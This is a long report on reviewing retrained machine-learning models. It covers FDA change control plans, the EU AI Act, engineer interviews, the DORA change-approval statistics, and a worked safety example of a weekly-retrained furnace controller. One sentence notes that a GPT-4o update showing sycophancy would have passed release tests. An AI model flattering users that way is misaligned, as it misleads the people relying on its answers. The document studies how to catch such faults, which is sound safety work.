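Another of the FDA's examples is software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's. The guidance uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures in the table are invented. The impact assessment is also invented.

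| Part of the plan | For the alarm |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | Significantly fewer false alarms, and sensitivity no more than 3 points below the original 90% |
| Impact assessment | A model that sounds fewer alarms might miss an unstable patient; the limit on sensitivity controls this risk |

Suppose the retrained model detects 89% of the unstable episodes in the test data. That is above the limit of 87%, but the test is only a sample, so the maker has to show that the true sensitivity is unlikely to be below the limit. With sensitivity s and n episodes, an approximate lower bound is

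lower bound = s − 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

At the same detection rate, the model passes with 1,000 episodes, because the lower bound is 87.1%, but fails with 400, because the bound is 85.9%.

Because the comparison is with the original device, successive updates cannot each give up another 3 points.

If the new version also produces significantly fewer false alarms, the maker can install it without applying to the FDA. The maker records the change, updates the labelling and informs users.

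The FDA then describes a different result, in which the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker has to submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

### When a retrained model fails

If a retrained model does not meet the criteria, the maker records the failure and does not install the model. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, as might be the case with a corrupted data file.

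Nothing in this rule prevents the maker from training another version and trying again. Suppose a version that is slightly too insensitive has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests one such version a month for a year. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Reusing the same test data is also a problem because developers gradually learn what it contains. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

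A maker can also depart from the protocol without failing a test. In one example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different standard for correct answers than the one in its plan, so it needs a new application even though the plan included the retraining. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), summarizing the August 2025 guidance, likewise writes that updates have to follow the plan exactly. Installing a significant change that departs from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond by seizing the device or seeking an injunction.

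Rejecting the new version leaves patients with the old one, even if the maker retrained the model because its performance had declined. A good plan would therefore also specify when to restrict or withdraw the current version. Makers could cover this when they answer the FDA's question about how they will respond to unexpected deficiencies in performance.

At least one maker has described an update under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* concerns Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for particular subgroups. This subgroup requirement is stricter than requiring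 a better average score, although it would still allow negative flips within a subgroup.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for such plans among AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

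The two counts are hard to reconcile. If all 28 were among the 43, only 15 of the other 626 devices, about 2%, would have had a plan. It seems more likely that the studies counted differently than that plans peaked so sharply in 2024. Either way, a large majority of devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models. Others may find it hard to specify tests for a model that does not exist yet, or prefer to apply again once they have one. The FDA does not seem inclined to offer an easier route. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* notes that the agency refused a petition to waive its usual review for software that detects abnormalities in scans.

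The public sees only a summary of each plan. Of the 43 summaries, 90% listed the planned modifications, 83% mentioned a protocol, 74% explained how the maker would notify users and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. These figures include any summary that covered the topic, even if it lacked the detail a hospital would need to judge the plan. Among the plans that explained notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and 30% on writing to users directly. A nurse may not reread the instructions for an alarm that has been on the ward for two years, and so may miss the change.

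The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the modifications already made, the data supporting them and the device's current performance. A device maker that followed this advice would give users far more information than a carmaker's RXSWIN, which identifies the approved software but doesn't describe how its behaviour has changed.

### Changes "pre-determined" under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) is closer to the FDA's approach than to the draft annex. A high-risk AI system has to go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale and again after a "substantial modification". A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

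Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant as it changes.

The main difference from the FDA's system is who agrees to the plan. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself and can therefore approve its own future changes, much as a carmaker decides for itself whether an update affects an approval. An authority may examine the documentation later, but the changes may already be in service by then.

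The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The listed uses include safety components in the supply of gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general, so a furnace controller might not be covered. Drug regulators are still working out what the change means for them. In June, EMA's data group asked Commission staff for a summary of its possible effects on medicines regulation.

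### How quickly a fixed model goes out of date

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that approving a device once is not enough for AI, because models evolve as they encounter new data. But a fixed model does not evolve; its accuracy falls as its surroundings change. This is a good reason to monitor the model and replace it in time, but not necessarily to let it update itself.

Whether the company can replace it in time depends on how fast accuracy falls and how long a full retest takes. The company should start work on a new version when accuracy drops to

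starting point = lowest acceptable accuracy + loss per week × weeks needed for a new version

Suppose the vial model is 98% accurate when new and must stay at or above 95%, and that training, testing and approving a new version takes 12 weeks. If the model loses 0.05 percentage points a week, work on its replacement has to start when accuracy reaches 95.6%, which is 48 weeks after installation. Roughly one approved replacement a year would be enough, so a ban on self-updating would be a small burden on the company.

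If a model loses 0.3 points a week, the formula gives 98.6%, which is higher than the model's accuracy on the first day. Even if work on a replacement began immediately, the model would become unacceptable after ten weeks, two weeks before the replacement was ready. The company would have to shorten the retest, switch to a simpler method for a while, or do without the model. For processes that change this fast, the European draft nearly bans learned models in critical work.

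The calculation also assumes a steady decline, but new tooling or a new raw material can suddenly make a model inaccurate. Clause 10.1 deals with that better than monitoring does, if the company evaluates the model before making the change.

### Hazards that nobody put in the plan

The intensive-care alarm shows that a plan's tests may not cover everything a retrained model can do. Its maker noticed that the retrained model could predict instability, but none of the tests checked for that. If the model had also reduced false alarms and nobody had noticed the predictions, it would have met every criterion in the plan. A nurse who answered an early alarm might then have found a stable patient, assumed the alarm was false and silenced it.

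The same thing could happen with almost any list of tests written in advance. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy before April 2025, so the GPT-4o update would have passed under a plan based on them. The FDA reduces this danger by keeping plans narrow, since retraining on more data of the same kind is less likely to cause surprises than introducing a new type of sensor. Outside review of the impact assessment also helps, although it happens before the retrained model exists.

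Plans can also become outdated. If a hospital changes its sensors or staffing, the risks the maker assessed may no longer be the main ones. The guidance sets no date for reviewing a plan again, whereas OSHA requires plants to revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years. When a maker later applies for some other change, the FDA wants a summary of the modifications made under the plan but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

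Clause 10.1 of the European draft would help here because, under it, a change in the process around a model prompts a new evaluation. A plant could combine this clause with an American-style plan that authorises a narrow type of retraining in advance. Each version would stay fixed while in use. Any change to the equipment or the process would suspend the authorisation until somebody had checked that the plan still made sense. Installing the larger fuel valve, for example, would stop automatic replacement of the furnace controller until an engineer had reviewed the limits and the test cases.

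This would restrict retraining more than it might seem, since changes to the equipment or the process often make retraining necessary. In a plant with MOC, somebody should already be reviewing those equipment changes, and the same review could cover the controller.

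## Why retraining usually goes ahead without a hazard review

A medical device maker that ignores its FDA plan risks having its product seized. Most teams that retrain models have no such regulator and decide for themselves what a new version has to go through. The most detailed evidence about how they decide comes from *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 18 engineers responsible for models in service. The interviews took place during 2021 and 2022 and lasted 45 to 75 minutes each. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and kept recruiting until new interviews produced no new themes. The engineers worked on products such as advertising, banking software, chatbots and self-driving cars. None worked on plant control, so their answers are only indirect evidence about learned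 controllers.

### A job on a schedule

MOC begins when a person requests a change, but scheduled retraining can run without one. Eight of the 18 engineers described running automatic model tasks, such as retraining, in the same scheduled job that fetches and cleans the data. One engineer at a cybersecurity company said the team had begun retraining daily because it wanted to start simply, with a single job to process the new data and no need to worry about the model going stale.

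People who set up scheduled retraining naturally think of a new version as upkeep, and so do some safety specialists. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for showing that machine learning is safe enough for critical uses, states that a company can put a new model into service as an "offline maintenance activity". In a plant, this label makes a new version sound like a replacement in kind, which is exempt from management-of-change review. The label would suit a retraining run that only restored the old behaviour, but running on schedule doesn't show that it did.

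None of the engineers reported using a scientific method to decide how often to retrain. Intervals ranged from an hour to a few months, and one engineer at a financial technology company called the choice "finger to the wind". Another team needed three to four hours to train its model, so it started a new run as soon as the last one finished. When retraining is scheduled this way, no one proposes the change or states a reason for it, whereas the US process safety rule requires a technical basis for every change.

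A drift alarm at least gives a reason to retrain, though it may be the wrong one. According to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of Stanford course notes, a large percentage of apparent drift comes from internal errors, such as bugs in the software that prepares the data. Retraining can hide such an error, just as refitting a predictive controller can hide a sticking valve.

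Shankar and colleagues had expected deployment to be largely automatic, but they found that engineers personally checked the results and decided when a change could move from a small group of users to a larger one, which is a form of authorisation. However, a team that starts a training run every three to four hours produces six to eight versions a day, and someone is unlikely to consider each of them. Engineers probably supervised mainly the changes they had designed, such as a new input, and the scheduled job then repeated the training on its own.

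### What a new version has to pass

The interviewed engineers promoted a change only if it improved a business measure, such as the share of visitors who click on an advertisement or subscribe. For a furnace, the same rule would favor changes that increase output or save fuel.

Many teams also checked more than average performance. They added past failures to their test data, and some built separate tests for groups of cases that the model handled badly. Companies with more at stake, such as developers of self-driving cars, had dedicated teams for this work. A plant could do the same, but tests based on past failures can only be built after something has failed, and the first failure in a furnace may be a burst tube, whereas a HAZOP team tries to identify failures before they happen.

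In *SRE for ML*, a talk about keeping machine learning systems running at Google, Underwood (2021) summed up the condition for promoting a model to production as "Basically that it works". Signs that it doesn't work include incomplete data, slow training, a model that fails to load and a significant change in quality. For retrained models, Underwood suggested predicting reliability from the average of the model's previous runs.

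This is a sensible way to predict whether tonight's run will finish, but it reveals little about rare faults. If 5% of new versions had a dangerous fault, the chance of seeing none in 50 runs would be

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

and the average would then predict perfect reliability. Even this assumes that someone would have recognised the fault when it occurred. The two months of trouble-free service at Flixborough were misleading for a similar reason.

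### Who knows enough to review it

Anyone reviewing a new furnace controller would need to know how the vendor or data scientist trained it, how the furnace behaves at low oil flow, and which of the controller's responses the last hazard review relied on. The data scientist, the plant engineer and the vendor are each likely to know only part of this. Nobody seems to have studied how the three work together, but knowledge is scattered even among machine learning engineers.

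Many of those interviewed had not built the original version of the model they maintained, and one company had models that were six or seven years old. Engineers had trouble interpreting automatic data checks after the colleague who had set the limits left. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the same interviews, describes undocumented "tribal knowledge" that builds up when people change a pipeline quickly to fix a bug. Underwood asked whether a model's developers or the engineers who run the system should deal with problems in the model's quality, and called the question "unsolved".

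Quick fixes add to the difficulty. When a model made a mistake, engineers often wrote a rule to correct its output because retraining would have taken much longer. The rules accumulated, a pattern process safety engineers call creeping change. One engineer thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else would fail.

A reviewer would also have to understand the software around the model. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, and finds that most of its outages had little to do with machine learning. The Stanford notes give the count as 60 of 96. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) attributes 30% of the outages to machine learning and 40% to the difficulties of spreading work across computers, and lists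 an "incorrectly validated rollout" among the usual causes. The two accounts don't quite agree, since 60 of 96 would leave 37.5% for machine learning rather than 30%, but their categories may differ.

These figures support a hazard review of the pipeline itself more than they support skipping the review of each new set of parameters. The study counted outages, and a version that runs smoothly but gives worse answers in rare cases may never cause one. A hazard review of the pipeline might also have caught Cloudflare's oversized file.

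### Changing anything changes everything

Reviewers often find mistakes by reading code. A manager at a self-driving car company told Shankar and colleagues that someone had swapped two variables in a change to the training code. Accuracy was high, and the team found the mistake only because somebody read the code out of curiosity. When a pipeline retrains a model with the same code and new data, reviewers have no code change to read.

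Concentrating on the part of the model that changed does not work either. A model mixes its inputs together, so when one input changes, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs.

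A very simple model shows the effect. Suppose it estimates the temperature of the furnace tubes from two thermometers, A and B, whose random errors are independent. Training weights each thermometer by its precision:

weight of A = (1 ÷ a²) ÷ (1 ÷ a² + 1 ÷ b²)

where a and b are the typical sizes of the two errors. If the errors are equally large, each thermometer gets a weight of 0.5. A technician then replaces A with a better thermometer, whose error is half as large, and the pipeline retrains the model. The weights become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, although nobody has touched B.

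The new version is more accurate on average, so it passes the gate. But if thermometer A fails and reads 50 °C low, the estimate is now 40 °C too low instead of 25 °C, and the controller burns more fuel to compensate. If a hazard review assumed that one faulty thermometer could never throw the estimate off by more than 30 °C, that assumption is now false.

Ordinary maintenance can have a similar effect without any retraining. Sculley and colleagues describe a model trained on a wrongly calibrated input. Its parameters compensate for the error, so its output becomes wrong when somebody corrects the calibration. Sculley and colleagues also warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Another controller at the plant might use the tube temperature estimate this way, and a review of the furnace alone would miss it.

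Many of the changes made by retraining have a negligible effect, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. ICI's form for small modifications asked assessors to underline whatever the proposal would alter. For a retrained neural network controller, they would have to underline every response, so the form would no longer help them decide where to look.

The review therefore has to rely on tests of the controller's behaviour. Sculley and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's predictions for changes, both overall and within separate slices of the data. For inputs that change without warning, they suggest using a frozen copy until somebody has fully vetted the new version, which is close to MOC for data.

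### The case against heavier review

Software companies have long required approval for changes, often with discouraging results. The best-known figures come from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. Its 2019 report, *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle), draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals.

Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the report says that earlier research had linked heavy approval to fewer failures, but the surrounding text contradicts it, so it is probably a mistake.) According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an earlier analysis of the 2014 to 2017 surveys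 found that external approval correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a batch of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and engineers have ten changes to search for the fault. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 findings and adds that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

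Boards also reject few changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a study by Britain's financial regulator of about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because people may prepare a proposal more carefully if they know someone will examine it. Kletz thought the modifications that remained under ICI's procedure were better. But a board that never rejects anything should at least be able to identify proposals it has improved.

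DORA still recommends review by a colleague during development, automated testing, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a strong correlation between effective change management and systems that stay available, but no benefit from sending every change to a board.

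### Whether the findings apply to a plant

Surveys like these show only correlation, and companies often add approvals because their releases have been failing, as DORA itself observes. In an invented example, boards cut the failure rate of troubled teams from 40% to 25%, and other teams, which have no board, also have a failure rate of 25%. A survey would find no difference between the two groups, and so no evidence that boards help.

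The figure of 2.6 also depends partly on how DORA defined performance. Its four measures were how often a team released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from a failure, and what share of changes failed. Waiting for approval makes releases less frequent and slower to reach users, so a company could rank poorly on speed even if its changes never failed.

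The finding about failed changes doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the change failure rate, which RedMonk (2025) says consistently behaved like an outlier among DORA's measures. In 2024 DORA added a second measure of instability, the share of deployments that were unplanned and caused by problems in production. If the original measure was noisy, the surveys could have missed a real benefit.

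A more serious difference is that the best software teams can tolerate mistakes. Fewer than 15% of their changes failed, compared with 46 to 60% for the worst teams, and they recovered in minutes instead of weeks, according to *State Of Dev Ops Report*. New Relic says they recovered 2,604 times faster. At a failure rate of 15%, a furnace controller retrained every week would have nearly eight failed changes a year. A website might tolerate that many, but a plant could only if the fuel shut-off worked every time it was needed.

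A software failure can cause large losses even if it is fixed within minutes. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Fast recovery also depends on noticing the failure. One engineer at a finance company told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on the model's live predictions always arrived at least two weeks late.

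DORA's argument for small, frequent changes is weaker for models too. Editing one line of a program usually leaves most of it unchanged, but retraining a network from scratch can change its answers throughout, as the experiments with random seeds showed. Retraining weekly therefore doesn't necessarily change the controller less each time than retraining monthly. Starting each run from the old parameters might reduce the differences, but somebody would still have to measure them.

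Newer evidence suggests that light approval works only while testing keeps up with the number of changes. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* surveyed nearly 5,000 software professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025, and also drew on more than 100 hours of qualitative data (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues). By then, 95% of respondents had adopted AI. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as higher throughput, often with less stability. The 2025 edition also dropped the performance tiers that the figure of 2.6 was based on.

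CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that AI-driven changes broke more often and took longer to fix, though a small minority of teams increased volume without losing stability. Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month and responded by working on testing, monitoring and its capacity to reverse changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) describes DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment in AI as a warning that AI amplifies chaos in organisations that lack, among other things, strong reviews. These reports concern program code, but automated retraining also produces changes faster than people can examine them.

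DORA's findings are a good argument against sending every retrained controller to a distant committee, which would probably approve nearly all of them, but not against having people who know the furnace review the hazards of versions that behave differently.

### What nobody has studied

No published study seems to have examined how hazardous plants review retrained controllers. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) noted that little was known about machine learning in production, even at large companies built around data. A later survey of practitioners, *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), asked which tools they use to automate retraining and what percentage of projects monitor their models. Its research questions do not cover who approves a new version or whether anyone considers the harm it could do.

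Nobody knows what share of retrained controllers gets a hazard review. The claim that most go without one is an inference from other industries and a few published accounts, such as Liveline's. Among the possible reasons, the evidence is strongest for retraining that runs on a schedule without anyone requesting it, and weakest for the division of knowledge between plant engineers and vendors. Interviews, version logs and MOC registers from a dozen plants would fill much of the gap.

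Finding out whether reviews work would take an experiment. A company could give reviewers a mixture of sound and deliberately faulty controllers in a simulator, then count how many faulty ones they stopped and how many sound ones they rejected. Suppose one method of review stops 60% of the faulty versions and another stops 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about

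(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

faulty versions for each method. Engineers could produce that many in a simulator without waiting for accidents.

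## A worked example: a furnace controller retrained every week

This example uses an invented plant with 40 furnaces. Each furnace has its own learned controller, and software retrains every controller once a week. The plant holds enough flammable liquid to fall under the US process safety rule. The figures are also invented, but published experiments give a rough check on some of them.

### One retraining run, clause by clause

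The table takes one furnace's new version through the requirements of OSHA's rule.

| Requirement | Result | For a new controller version |
|---|---|---|
| Written change procedure | Transfers | The procedure names retrained controllers as changes |
| Exemption for replacements in kind | Needs translating | The specification has to cover the controller's responses as well as its score |
| Technical basis | Needs translating | What changed in the furnace, and why new parameters are the right answer to it |
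| Impact on safety and health | Needs translating | Both versions run on the same listed situations |
| Changes to operating procedures | Needs translating | Procedures describe the limits on every version, not one version's logic |
| Time period | Transfers | Each version has an end date |
| Authorisation | Fails each week | 40 informed signatures a week |
| Informing and training staff before start-up | Fails each week | 40 briefings a week for every operator |
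| Updated process safety information | Transfers | The file gains the reference version and its limits |
| Pre-startup safety review | Fails as written | The furnace does not stop, so there is no start-up |
| Hazard analysis revalidated every five years | Fails | 260 versions of each controller between analyses |
| Inspection and testing of interlocks | Transfers | Technicians test the fuel shut-off whichever version is running |

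Authorisation and training fail because of the pace. Someone who had to sign for 40 versions every week would soon stop reading them, and briefing 20 operators on every version would take 41,600 individual briefings a year.

OSHA's rule places the pre-startup safety review before hazardous chemicals enter the process, but the software replaces the controller while hot oil is already flowing through the tubes. The review's checks are still useful, and software can confirm just before the swap that the file matches the approved one and that the shut-off is working.

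The rule also requires the employer to certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate. Procedures that gave the limits every version must meet could stay accurate for a year, and operators would find them easier to learn than procedures that described how one version behaves, which would be out of date within a week.

### What 2,080 changes a year require

Retraining 40 controllers every week produces 2,080 changes a year. Suppose the plant's engineers have time to review 300 controller changes a year on top of their other work. If a full hazard review takes five people six hours, reviewing every version would take 62,400 hours a year, the work of about 37 full-time staff.

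Testing can replace some of this work, but rare failures need a lot of it. Suppose the plant wants 95% confidence that a new version mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes of low oil flow. The number n of failure-free trials has to satisfy

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. A furnace that has one low-flow episode a month would take 250 years to produce 3,000, so the trials have to run in a simulator. At a minute each, 3,000 trials take one computer about 50 hours, which fits within the week. The formula also assumes independent trials, so if the simulator starts every trial from one of the same 50 recorded situations, 3,000 runs provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

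Confidence of 95% for each version is also weaker than it sounds over a whole year, because a version that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 episodes still has a 5% chance of passing. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, deals with this by dividing one allowance for errors among successive updates. If the plant shares a 5% allowance equally among 2,080 versions, each needs

n ≈ ln(2,080 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 10,600

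failure-free trials, about three and a half times as many.

When people have to judge the results, Balachandran's method saves most of the effort by having them judge only the cases where the two versions give different answers. Neither version can be better on a case where they agree. For harmless updates that changed more than 1% of answers, reaching a verdict took a median of 327 human judgements, compared with 2,906 when cases were chosen without regard to disagreement. The experiments used text, image and document classifiers, whereas two furnace controllers seldom choose exactly the same valve position, so a plant would have to define how close counts as the same. The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. Under sudden simulated shifts, an interval that should have missed the true difference in at most 5% of runs missed it in 15.9%.

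### How many bad versions get through

Suppose 2% of new versions are harmful, meaning that they would overheat the tubes in some situation, and that the promotion gate misses a fifth of those. Then 0.4% of retraining runs put a harmful version into service. For one controller over a year,

chance of at least one harmful release = 1 − 0.996⁵² ≈ 19%

The whole plant should expect 2,080 × 0.004 ≈ 8 harmful releases a year.

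The 0.4% is a guess, but it isn't obviously too high. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the rule of accepting any update that scores better on validation data. Across five collections of classification tasks, 12.5 to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on data held out from the start. If that share were 20% in the plant, and one in fifty of those updates were dangerous, the result would again be 0.4%.

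This happens because the rule uses the same data to choose the best of several candidates and to judge it, which favours a candidate that scored well by luck. Small gains were the least reliable. Of the accepted updates that appeared to gain half a percentage point or less, 38 to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that appeared to gain more than two points. A controller retrained every week will probably show mostly small gains.

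Sunaryono's stricter gate selects a candidate using two-thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third, rotating which third is held out. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. With this gate, false improvements fell to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. If dangerous versions became rarer in the same proportion, which nobody has tested, the plant would have fewer than one harmful release a year instead of eight. Because the gate measures average performance, the plant would still need separate limits for situations such as low oil flow.

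### A year of small steps

Suppose each version may open the fuel valve up to 1% further at low oil flow than the version before it. If every update goes in the same direction, the total after a year is

1.01⁵² − 1 ≈ 68%

Carbon builds up in the tubes steadily, so the updates are likely to go mostly in one direction. If they went up or down at random, they would typically leave a difference of only about 7%. If the limit were a 5% difference from the reference version, the fifth such update in the same direction would trigger a review.

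Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this kind of drift in a diagnostic test. The developer in the simulation kept submitting models that were slightly worse in either sensitivity or specificity and slightly better in the other. When the policy compared each model only with the last approved one, sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.72 after about nine updates, and specificity fell just as far.

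Comparing only with the first version also has a weakness, because a model can lose most of its improvement and still pass if it remains better than the original. In another simulation, the models first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Sensitivity ended at 0.75 when each model was compared only with the first version, and at 0.80 when it was compared with every version approved before it. This supports the FDA's advice to compare a new version with both the original and the latest one.

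*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these policies control errors reliably only while the data distribution stays the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, their most careful policy averaged a sensitivity of 0.69, worse than the 0.71 from never updating. They had also made the proposed models worse on average, which a plant would hope to avoid. Still, a furnace controller needs retraining because its data change, so passing a statistical gate cannot be the only condition for release.

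### An envelope for automatic retraining

The plant could review a set of limits thoroughly, then let retraining proceed automatically within them, much as a PCCP authorises listed changes in advance. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar division for medical software, in which experts comprehensively analyse the system every couple of years and an automatic policy approves updates in between.

A hazard review team first studies the retraining pipeline together with one version of the controller, which becomes the reference version. It lists the situations that matter to safety and sets a limit for each. These limits are the envelope. For the furnace they might be:

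- at low oil flow, the fuel valve is never more than 2 percentage points further open than under the reference version
- with one thermometer reading 50 °C low, the simulated tube temperature stays below 600 °C
- in normal running, the valve position differs from the reference version's by more than 2 points in at most 5% of cases.

OSHA's guidance lets operators adjust a process within established limits without a change review. Retraining within the envelope similarly needs no review, but the envelope limits how the controller responds as well as where it may set the valve.

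Engineers can also set limits on the parameters themselves. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for every parameter and proves that any combination of values within those ranges keeps a stated average accuracy on a given task. If training moves a parameter outside its range, software moves it back to the edge. The proof therefore covers every later update, whatever data produced it.

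They demonstrated this on image and text classifiers, but updated only the final layer in the larger systems. The calculated ranges become more conservative as networks get deeper, and can leave the early layers almost unable to change. For the furnace, the proof would cover only performance on data from the old conditions, which may no longer apply.

### When a version needs a review

| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Versions a year |
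|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The version meets every limit and nothing around the furnace has changed | The team that approved the envelope | 1,872 |
| Short review | The version exceeds a limit that no safeguard depends on | An authorised engineer and an operator | 166 |
| Full review | A listed trigger applies | A hazard review team and an independent approver | 42 |

The last column assumes that 90% of versions take the automatic route, 8% need a short review and 2% need a full one. With each envelope renewed once a year, the plant has 248 reviews to do and time for 300.

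The triggers for a full review include exceeding the low-flow or thermometer limit, a new sensor or type of network, a modification to the furnace, and any activation of the fuel shut-off caused by the controller's commands. An update pushed by a supplier would also need a full review if the plant could not run it on the listed situations first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds several triggers that are easier to forget, such as recalibrating a sensor, updating firmware and changing the network. It recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change, with targeted tests for minor ones.

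The size of a change alone is a poor trigger for review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws a comparison with the aviation standard for software tools used in certification, which requires a tool to be requalified if a change affects the relationship between its outputs and what the certification has to establish, however small the change looks. On the furnace, a difference of 3 points in valve position could invalidate the calculation behind the shut-off at low oil flow, but might only waste fuel in normal running.

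The scheme depends heavily on 90% of versions staying inside the envelope. After the 40 renewals, the engineers have time to review 260 versions a year, so they fall behind if more than 12.5% leave the envelope. Retraining from new random starting points could easily push the share above that, because networks trained this way disagree so much in experiments. To reduce the number of reviews, the plant could start each run from the old parameters, penalise unnecessary differences, or retrain less often. At Liveline's average of 3.2 cycles a quarter, the 40 controllers would produce 512 versions a year, and the engineers could keep up even if half of them needed review.

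Equipment or process changes trigger 68% of Liveline's retraining cycles, which would be 348 of the 512, and each would call for a full review. The plant could cope only by combining these reviews with the MOC reviews of the equipment changes.

If a new version leaves the envelope, the pipeline may also discard it and keep the old one, as long as the old one still meets the limits on the furnace in its current condition. The plant should count discarded versions, because repeated attempts make it more likely that one will pass by chance.

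### The fuel shut-off

Some harmful versions will pass every test, so the scheme still relies on the separate fuel shut-off. The shut-off should use its own thermometer and contain no learned components, and the retraining pipeline should have no access to its settings.

Suppose the shut-off fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the furnace needs it, and that each of the eight harmful versions a year causes one such occasion. Then the expected number of overheated furnaces is

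8.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08 a year, or one about every 12 years

That is far too often for an accident that could burst a tube and start a fire. A shut-off ten times as reliable would reduce the rate to one accident in 120 years. With the original shut-off, retraining at Liveline's pace would reduce harmful releases to about two a year and accidents to one in 49 years.

A calculation that starts from the tested situation gives a much more reassuring figure. If each furnace has 12 low-flow episodes a year, the controller mishandles 1 in 1,000, and the shut-off fails 1 time in 100, then for all 40 furnaces

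40 × 12 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005 a year, or one about every 200 years

The two answers differ because the second covers only low oil flow and assumes that every version meets its limit there. If the first is more accurate, most of the risk comes from situations that nobody listed or that the simulator gets wrong, and more low-flow trials would reduce it very little.

### A sample record

This record is for a version that left the envelope and received a short review.

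| Entry | Furnace 3, version 58 |
|---|---|
| Change | Replaces version 57 on 6 September |
| Technical basis | Carbon in the tubes: at full firing the oil leaves 3 °C too cold. A technician found no fault in the valve or thermometers |
| Compared with | Version 57, and reference version 46, reviewed on 14 June |
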